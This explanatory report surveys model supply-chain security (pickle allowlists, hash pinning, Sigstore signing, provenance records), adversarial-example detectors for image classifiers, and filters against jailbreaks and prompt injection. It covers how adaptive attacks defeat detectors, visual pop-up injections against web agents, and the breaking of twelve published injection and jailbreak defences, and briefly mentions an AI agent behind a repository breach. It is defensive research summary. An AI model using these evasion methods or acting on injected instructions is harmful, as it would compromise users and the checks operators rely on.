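Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on the 84 malicious files. PickleBall and the weights-only unpickler both blocked every malicious file, but PickleBall correctly loaded 201 harmless models (79.8%), while the unpickler loaded only 157 (62.3%). PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and added less than 2% to the median loading time.

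Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image recognition models, whose files often refer to the same function by different names. A firm that uses YOLO would see a far higher failure rate than average. All 76 models from the popular sentence_transformers library loaded correctly. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

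PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files needs some caution because none of the 84 files was designed to get past PickleBall. Existing scanners had found 82 of them, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. An attacker who knows the allowlist might combine permitted functions to do something harmful. Kellas and colleagues had seen no such attack, but they leave open whether one is possible. PickleBall also does not check the weights or restrict separate scripts that a user chooses to run. To guard against those scripts, the retailer needs to isolate the machine that loads the model.

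### Pinning to a hash

After checking a model, a retailer can request it by its commit identifier to get the exact same version next time. This also protects against reused account names. The retailer can record a hash of each file and have its software refuse any file that doesn't match.

As with training data, a matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, not that it was safe to begin with. If the retailer copies the hash from the download page, an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the hash.

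Pinning also doesn't cover anything that the model's code downloads later. JFrog found a model that scanners had marked as safe but that fetched a second, malicious model during loading. The first model's hash would still have matched. When Siddiq and colleagues analyzed custom code on Hugging Face, one of the tools they used produced 4,415 warnings about downloads without an integrity check.

When companies copy public models into an internal repository, the copying script often verifies nothing, according to tianpan.co, and later nobody can tell whether the internal copy still matches the original. Hashes are easiest to record during that first copy.

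### Signing a model

A hash identifies a file, and a signature connects it to a publisher. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, which it had developed with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, then presented a common format for the signatures. The tool works with models of any size and file type. It can use Sigstore, a public service for signing software, in the following way:

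1. The publisher's computer calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including settings and scripts.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path of each file next to its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
3. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or an employer's login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to that identity and expires within minutes.
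4. The computer signs the manifest with the key. It saves the signature and certificate in a small file that the publisher distributes with the model.
5. Sigstore records the event in a public log, which shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
6. Before loading the model, the downloader's software checks the signature, the certificate and the log record. It also recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

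In the last step, the downloader has to specify the expected identity and identity provider, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. Otherwise, the check would prove only that somebody had signed the model.

Because the certificate is short-lived, the publisher has no permanent signing key for a thief to steal. But a thief who takes over the publisher's login can obtain a new certificate and produce a valid signature. The public log helps reveal this, and OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1* advises publishers to watch it for signatures in their name that they did not make. Organisations can also sign with their own keys instead of relying on Sigstore, but then they have to protect those keys.

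A signature also guards against tampering at the repository. After the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Most downloaders had to rely on this statement, but anyone with a signed model could check it by verifying the publisher's signature, which an intruder in the repository cannot produce.

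Some large publishers do sign their models. NVIDIA signs those in its NGC catalogue. IBM has released signed Granite models with instructions for verifying them against a particular IBM email address, and says the feature is for its "security-conscious users". HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle, another model repository, is adopting the OpenSSF format.

There is less evidence that downloaders check model files. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found no cryptographic check of a model's origin in any of them. Careful developers are probably rare in that sample, since they would be more likely to avoid flagged models.

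### Does a signature make a model trustworthy?

According to Google (2025), signing is meant to let users verify that an application's model is exactly the one its developers created. This doesn't establish that the model is trustworthy. If the developers trained it on poisoned data, the signature would still be valid. The people behind the false Privacy Filter could also have given it a valid signature under their own identity, and only a user who checked that the signer was OpenAI would have noticed. That user would also have needed to learn OpenAI's correct signing identity from somewhere other than the false page.

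A developer's signature often can't verify the language model file that someone downloads, because people usually run quantised copies made by someone else instead of the files the developer signed. The publisher of a copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who published the copy, not whether it is a faithful conversion of the original.

A downloader can check a converted model file by repeating the conversion and comparing the hashes, but only if the publisher discloses enough to reproduce the file exactly. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that held no weights. None of the remaining 198 gave all the information a third party would need. This result was partly inevitable, because the study required a record of the compiler and processor settings, and GGUF has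 no field for them.

Those settings matter because computers round numbers differently. Some combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once, while others round twice. This small difference can change how the software scales a block of weights, which changes the file. Honest people can therefore get different hashes from the same original, so a mismatch does not prove tampering.

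Making model files reproducible looks feasible. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files they tried. After supplying the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact precision of each block of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files byte for byte on ordinary PC processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and worsened perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

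An approximate comparison is a poor substitute for exact rebuilding. When Liu and Tsai allowed for normal rounding differences, the comparison missed random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, as well as a targeted change. Exact rebuilding can't detect an original that someone designed to turn harmful when quantised, because nobody tampered with the conversion and the hashes match. The retailer's best option is probably to download signed full-precision weights, quantise them itself, test the result and sign it under its own identity. This requires a larger download and some computing time.

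### Provenance records

A provenance record describes where a model came from and what has happened to it since. One form is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a model's components. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) argues that users need information such as a model's training data, version and documented limitations. CycloneDX, a format for listing software components, has a version for machine learning. An early draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, would also record hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the conversion tool.

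The publisher writes these records, so a signature on one shows who made the statements, not whether they are true. The records can still help after something goes wrong. For example, if a popular base model turns out to have a backdoor, the retailer could search its records for every model derived from it.

Such a search would currently miss a great deal. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the models had no base model to name because developers trained them from scratch, but every trained model learned from some data.

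## Can a detector recognise an adversarial input to a classifier?

A signed and carefully checked model can still misclassify what customers send it. Suppose the retailer asks for a photo with every claim for damaged goods, and an image classifier labels each photo "damaged", "intact" or "unclear". A fraudster wants the classifier to label his photo of an intact kettle "damaged", so he changes the pixels slightly enough that a human reviewer would not notice.

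Write x for the original photo, x′ for the altered one and g(x) for the class that the classifier predicts. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here Δ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. An attacker who wants one particular class t must meet the stricter condition g(x′) = t. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) lists three common ways to measure the change. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps. The limit is a rough substitute for whether a person would notice the change, which is hard to measure.

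An ordinary classifier must label every input. A detector adds the option to reject an input, written ⊥, and the retailer could pass rejected photos to staff. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines such a system as robust on a photo x if it labels the unaltered x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Robust accuracy is the share of photos that meet both conditions. Without the first condition, a system that rejected every photo would have perfect robust accuracy.

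Detecting an adversarial input seems easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector doesn't need to work out what an altered photo really shows. For years most researchers assumed it was easier.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues start from the observation that images hold more detail than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker room to hide changes. They remove some of this detail with simple filters called squeezers. One reduces the number of colour levels, and others smooth each pixel by comparing it with its neighbours or with similar patches elsewhere in the image. The prediction for an honest photo should hardly change, whereas a finely tuned alteration may stop working. The detector has four steps:

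1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of each class.
2. Make several squeezed copies and run the classifier on each.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and those of the original. This sum is the L1 distance. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different class each time.
4. Take the largest of these distances as the score, and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

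With p(x) for the list of class probabilities, the score is

score(x) = max ‖p(x) − p(x squeezed)‖₁, taken over all the squeezed copies

The defender sets the threshold using honest images only, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The first photo is a genuine one of a damaged kettle, and the second is the fraudster's altered photo of an intact kettle.

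| Image | "damaged" | "intact" | "unclear" | L1 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest photo, original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | |
| Honest photo, fewer colours | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Honest photo, smoothed | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Altered photo, original | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | |
| Altered photo, fewer colours | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Altered photo, smoothed | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.60 |

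The distance for the smoothed copy of the altered photo is 0.80 + 0.79 + 0.01 = 1.60. With a threshold of 1.2, the detector rejects the altered photo and accepts the unaltered one, which scores 0.12. A detector that only reduced colours would have given the altered photo a score of 0.74 and accepted it, which is why Xu and colleagues combine squeezers.

The tests used eleven attack methods, none of which was designed to evade the detector. Across all the methods, the detector caught 98% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a false-positive rate of 4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes, it caught 85% at 5%, and on the larger photos of ImageNet it caught 86% at 8%. But on CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of the examples made with one of the oldest and simplest methods, perhaps because that method makes larger changes than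 the squeezers can undo. With a stricter limit of 1.28% false positives, overall detection on CIFAR-10 fell to 62%.

Xu and colleagues also tested an attack aimed at the detector itself, but only on MNIST. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels without limit, and on 1% within the customary limit. They considered the detector a serious obstacle for an informed attacker and left its robustness for further study. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) soon reported that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

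### The Mahalanobis detector

Other detectors examine the network's internal values. Just before a classifier gives its answer, its last hidden layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. Photos of the same class usually have similar features, so they form a cluster. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that measures how far a new image's features lie from the centre of the nearest cluster.

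The defender first averages the features of the training images in each class c, which gives the class mean μ_c. A covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, then records how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. With f(x) for the features of a new image, the score is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A score near 0 means the image is close to some class. A strongly negative score means it is far from all of them, and the detector rejects it.

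The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation by what is normal for that feature. Suppose two unrelated features typically deviate from the class mean by 10 and by 1. If an image deviates by 10 in the first feature, that adds (10/10)² = 1 to the squared distance. The same deviation in the second feature adds (10/1)² = 100. Without scaling, both would add the same amount, even though the second is much more unusual.

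To refine the score, Lee and colleagues change each image slightly in the direction that raises its score, which separates normal from abnormal images more clearly. They also calculate the score at several layers of the network and combine the results in a weighted sum, fitting the weights on known clean and adversarial images.

They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10 with a common type of network, the detector scored between 92% and nearly 100% on four attack methods. When they fitted the weights on the simplest attack alone, the lowest score fell to 78%. A retailer can't tell from the area under the curve how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-positive rate it can tolerate. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026)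 gives that figure for one standard attack on CIFAR-10. At 5% false positives, a Mahalanobis detector caught 98% of the adversarial examples, while a detector based on the classifier's confidence caught none.

All of these attacks were trying to fool only the classifier.

### The 2017 evaluation of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows what type of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. The third knows everything about the detector.

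All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made adversarial examples no harder to create, three made them only slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six of the ten were also much less effective than their inventors believed against an attacker who made no attempt to evade them, because the inventors had tested them on weak attacks.

One of the detectors was a classifier trained to recognise "adversarial" as an additional class. On MNIST, it flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. An attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes to the input only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier.

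The two results differ because the attacks search for different things. An ordinary attack looks for a small change that alters the label, without favouring images that look normal in other respects. The images it produces therefore tend to share side effects of the method, which a detector can learn to recognise. An informed attacker also requires the image to pass the detector. In these experiments, enough misclassified images lay within a small distance of the original that some also passed the detector. Testing a detector only on attacks that were not designed to evade it shows that it recognises the products of those particular methods, but a new method may not leave the same traces.

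Some of the traces that detectors look for were never reliable. One older detector, related to the Mahalanobis method, relied on adversarial images having unusual features for their predicted class. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than the originals.

The detector that held up best randomly switches off parts of the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the detector, largely failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They worked out why, redesigned the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as before, but they remained invisible. The detector would have appeared sound if the researchers had stopped after their first attempt, so a failed adaptive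 attack is fairly weak evidence for a detector, especially when the attack's designer also invented the detector and has an interest in its success.

Secrecy did not help much either, because adversarial examples transferred here too. On MNIST, up to 98% of the examples made against a similar system trained on different data also fooled the original system.

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to use strong attacks, show that an informed attacker fails, test on more than MNIST, and report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) sets the same limit and calls it unacceptable to reject a significant share of clean inputs that the classifier gets right. Many papers still use 5%. On 10,000 clean photos a day, the retailer would wrongly reject 500 at 5% and 100 at 1%. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* counts clean inputs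 as the "positives", as Lee and colleagues do, so a reader comparing papers has to check how each one defines the term.

Later detectors did no better for a while. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked four detectors that were then state of the art. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the attacks.

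### Tramèr's argument

A run of broken detectors doesn't prove that the next one will fail, but Tramèr gives a general reason for doubt. Suppose that a detector has a robust accuracy of 75% against changes of up to ε. He shows how to build from it a classifier that never rejects anything and has a robust accuracy of at least 75% against changes of up to ε/2. The classifier handles a possibly altered image x̂ as follows:

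1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on a photo x, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x̂. Every image in the search is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. At that distance the detector either gives the correct label or rejects the image, so any label the search finds is correct. The search always finds a label, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

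Nobody can use this classifier in practice, because the search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr proposes using the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A claim about a detector at ε therefore deserves as much suspicion as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2, which can be compared with well-tested records for classifiers.

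Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. The results for feature squeezing implied at least 67% on ImageNet, where the best classifier reached 54%. The corresponding figures for the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 were 81% and 59%.

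Tramèr calculated most of these claims himself, by subtracting false positives, missed attacks and ordinary errors from 100%. He also treated results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case. This is slightly unfair to Xu and colleagues, who had said that adaptive attacks needed more study, but a buyer who reads "85% detected" will probably take it as a claim about attackers in general.

If a detector is claimed to offer a very large gain, either the claim is wrong or the work contains an unrecognised breakthrough in classification. Smaller gains are still possible, because the argument allows a detector to be robust at twice the ε of a classifier. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an inefficient detector robust at ε, although this detector may reject more clean images. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven,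 fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector reached 37% at an L∞ limit of 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

The argument does not refute any particular detector. Someone may still find a way to turn extra computation into robustness, which would make an inefficient classifier with a high score less surprising. The argument is also about the worst possible input within ε, which a real attacker may never find. The phishing pages and false identity checks described earlier involved cropping, blurring and masks, and a detector that an expert could defeat may still stop many such attempts. Repeated failures may also reveal an attacker if the defender keeps a history of queries.

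The proof does not apply to adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover part of an image. Researchers usually measure a patch's size by the number of adjoining pixels. The proof requires a measure under which two changes of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and patch size does not have this property.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Several recent papers consider attackers who know about the detector. *USAD* (2026), for example, tests a statistical detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector.

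*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images that fool the classifier and are designed to be hard for the verifier. After training, the classifier predicts a class for each image, and the system rejects the image if the verifier gives that class too low a probability. This adds one network run per image.

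The tests included direct attacks on the verifier, some with methods not used in training. All the examples in the table had already fooled the classifier. SVHN is a collection of house-number images, and STL-10 contains photos in ten classes.

| Dataset | Caught under the L∞ limit, at 1% / 5% false positives | Caught under the L2 limit, at 1% / 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22% / 39% | 1% / 3% |
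| SVHN | 25% / 42% | 2% / 2% |
| STL-10 | 29% / 47% | 47% / 62% |

The verifier was trained only on L∞ attacks, which probably explains why it is almost useless against L2 attacks on two of the datasets. Its good L2 result on STL-10 is harder to explain. Even under L∞, it misses more than half of the attacks. But Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked several older types of detector directly, including a simplified Mahalanobis detector, and under L∞ the verifier did substantially better than they did. Its figures are lower than the 85% or 98% in earlier papers because the test was much harder.

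They also pass Tramèr's check easily. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 5% false positives, 61% missed attacks and 7% ordinary errors from 100% leaves a robust accuracy of about 27% at a distance of 8/255. Tramèr lists a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at half that distance, so the claim does not require a breakthrough in robust classification.

Borji tested the Mahalanobis detector on images altered so heavily that people can no longer recognise the object, although the classifier keeps its original label with almost full confidence. In a small pilot, five participants recognised only about 8% of the most altered images. At 5% false positives, the detector flagged every one of these images, while detectors based on confidence flagged none. When the attack took the Mahalanobis detector into account, the detection rate dropped from 100% to 0%, and at least 99% of the images still kept their label.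 The same images also passed a second detector that Borji had fitted on separate data, so the attacker needs to know only what type of detector is in use. This test does not directly measure how well the detector recognises ordinary adversarial examples, which change the classifier's label without an obvious change to the image.

Borji also found a calibration error that a buyer could easily miss. One version of the detector seemed to resist the adaptive attack, but he had set its threshold on the same images he used to fit it. On new images its false-positive rate was 77%, so it had caught the attacks by rejecting most of its inputs.

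### Printed patches, and models that read images and text

An attacker outside a laboratory often can't edit the image file and has to put something in front of the camera. Printed patches can make an object detector, a model that locates people or things in a picture, miss what is there. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographs of 30 types of printed patch, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. Defences that worked well on digital images generally worked on the printed patches too. One exception was PAD, which found and removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches. This spoiled the object detector's results and, in a security camera, could be as harmful as the attack.

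There is less evidence on patches than on small pixel changes. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of shared test datasets, which has led several research groups to build their own. This makes results from different groups hard to compare.

Attackers can also target vision-language models, which take images and text together, by altering the images. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to separate a model's internal activity into many features, then checks for those that appear when someone has altered an image. The detection threshold is set to target 2% false positives on clean images. The tests include images from a different dataset and attacks made with a different method from those used to choose the features. This is a useful check, but an adaptive attack, designed to avoid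 the detector, is harder to withstand than an unfamiliar one. Half of the test images are adversarial, a far larger share than most services would see, so precision (the share of alarms that are correct) would be lower in use than reported.

Some visual attacks use changes that people can see. A web page can display a pop-up with instructions for an AI agent that reads the screen, a visual form of prompt injection. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences against such pages with two types of agent, one operating a whole computer and the other a browser. One detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but the attacks compromised the agents in 91.5% and 87% of cases. Retraining the detector on the study's attack pages reduced both compromise rates to 0%, but false alarms on harmless notices rose to 38.9% for the computer agent and 76.7%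 for the browser agent.

The retrained detector also raised alarms on more than 40% of the harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, where the original had raised none. It had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general, so the retailer's agent would stop at many ordinary websites. Because the detector trained on these same attack pages, the 0% is weak evidence of how it would perform if an attacker redesigned them.

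## Can a detector catch malicious text sent to a language model?

Researchers building a detector for altered photos can at least assume that the alteration is small, but someone who writes to a language model can use any words, in any language and at any length. Researchers therefore have no limit like ε within which to test a defence thoroughly. The harmful words may also look ordinary.

How ordinary malicious text looks depends on who the attacker is. A jailbreak comes from the user, while a prompt injection comes from whoever wrote an email or web page that the model reads for the user. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually seek content that could harm the public, while injections harm particular users, for instance by leaking their data or deleting their files.

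A filter can look for some malicious requests by subject. For example, a request to the retailer's chat assistant for instructions on making a nerve agent is wrong whoever sends it. Other requests can't be judged by their words alone. "Please forward the March orders to this address" is a normal instruction from the manager but may be an attack if it appears in a customer's email, so the filter also needs information about where the text came from.

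### Where the filter sits

Engineers can screen text at four points, and each has its own blind spot:

- An input filter reads the user's prompt before the model answers. It has to guess from the question what the answer will contain.
- An output filter reads the answer as the model writes it. It can find the harmful content itself, unless the attacker has persuaded the model to disguise it.
- A filter on tool results reads the emails, pages and files that an agent fetches, before they reach the model. Injections arrive by this route, mixed with a great deal of harmless text.
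- A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Probes are very cheap because the model has already done the computing, but only whoever runs the model can attach one. A retailer that rents a model over the internet can't.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built the best-documented filters against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. They worried most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a beginner would need correct help with many steps in a row.

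A filter needs many examples of harmful and harmless text to learn from, and real ones are scarce. Sharma and colleagues made their own:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is not. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is allowed and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions in every category on the list, and answers to them.
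3. Software varied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invented new attacks.
4. The researchers added harmless text from contractors, to keep false alarms down.
5. They trained language models to sort the results into harmful and harmless.

If a new danger appears, the developer can change the list and generate fresh examples.

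One of the resulting classifiers reads the prompt. The other reads the answer as it is written, and after every word or part of a word it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check on the finished text.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. One report appeared to meet that standard only because a programming error let some text through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

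The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is more than customers would accept. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that used smaller models and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's own safety training. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and required 23.7% more computation. The prototype had withstood human attackers, but no group of people had tried to break the later version.

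### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the output classifier in the older design never saw the question, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. Attackers who disguise answers this way get less accurate ones. Two such disguises cut a Claude model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. The gap between the two is worrying because someone may find a disguise that lowers accuracy even less.

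The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost half as much again as the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap probe in front of it. The probe calculates

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The system averages the probe's scores over recent text, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

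The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. For that traffic, the system combines the two scores before applying σ, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. This helps because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by paying people to attack them. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

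| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design adds less than 1% overhead to running the model, compared with 23.7% for the older design.

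The evidence that protection improved is weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, but the difference could be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. However, experts working outside the paid programme found some against the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

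Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. The older pair refused only 0.073% with its thresholds reset, so most of that drop does not come from the new design. Anthropic measured all these figures on its own products.

### A million requests a day

These refusal rates look tiny, but they have to be, because attacks are much rarer here than among the refund claims in the earlier example. A popular language model might receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Suppose its filter catches 95% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

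- true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alarms that are true = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 0.9%

About one alarm in 106 is real. A perfect detection rate would raise that only to about one in 101 (100 of 10,099 alarms). Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
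|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | about 1 in 2 |

Whether 1 in 12 is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system refuses to answer, about 1,000 people a day have to rephrase a harmless question, which is a nuisance. If a member of staff spends five minutes on every alarm, a false alarm rate of 1% creates more than 100 working days of work each day, and a rate of 0.1% creates about 11. If an alarm halts an agent in the middle of a job, an order may be left half processed.

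The probe in the 2026 design would send 55,000 of these million requests to a second classifier. That would be too many for human reviewers, but a classifier can handle that volume, so it is acceptable for most of the flagged requests to be harmless.

### Twelve published defences

These calculations use a fixed detection rate of 95%, but attackers who know the filter will try to lower it. Published defences against injections and jailbreaks are usually tested on fixed lists of old attacks, although research on image classifiers had already shown that such tests are misleading. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each of twelve such defences. They used automated searches that learned from failed attempts, and for some defences they also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

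| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Success rate of adapted automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | Every case tested |
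| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate filter, sold by Google | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

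Most of the original publications had reported attack success rates near zero. The reported rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%, on the same agent tasks where the adapted attack reached 96%.

MELON detects injected instructions by running the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent still tries to send the same email, for example, the instruction must have come from the fetched text. An attacker who knows about the second run can evade this check with an injection that behaves differently in each run.

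The four separate filters failed because many of the successful injections contained nothing plainly harmful and read like routine office messages. This makes injections hard to detect in general. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop much real office mail, and these filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the retailer would not see that score. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, and they did not measure the resources this took. The people in the competition had much less information, but collectively they still beat every defence they faced. On a subset where both could be compared,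 the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the humans in 100%. The success rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested them on different tasks.

Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve. Their task is easier in one respect, because a weapons filter only has to detect a narrow range of subjects, whereas an attacker can use an injection to request anything an agent can do.

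### Agent hijacking tests

NIST had found the same pattern in a complete agent some months earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests on an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with email, files, travel bookings and a bank. In each trial it had a legitimate task, but the data it read included an instruction to do something harmful.

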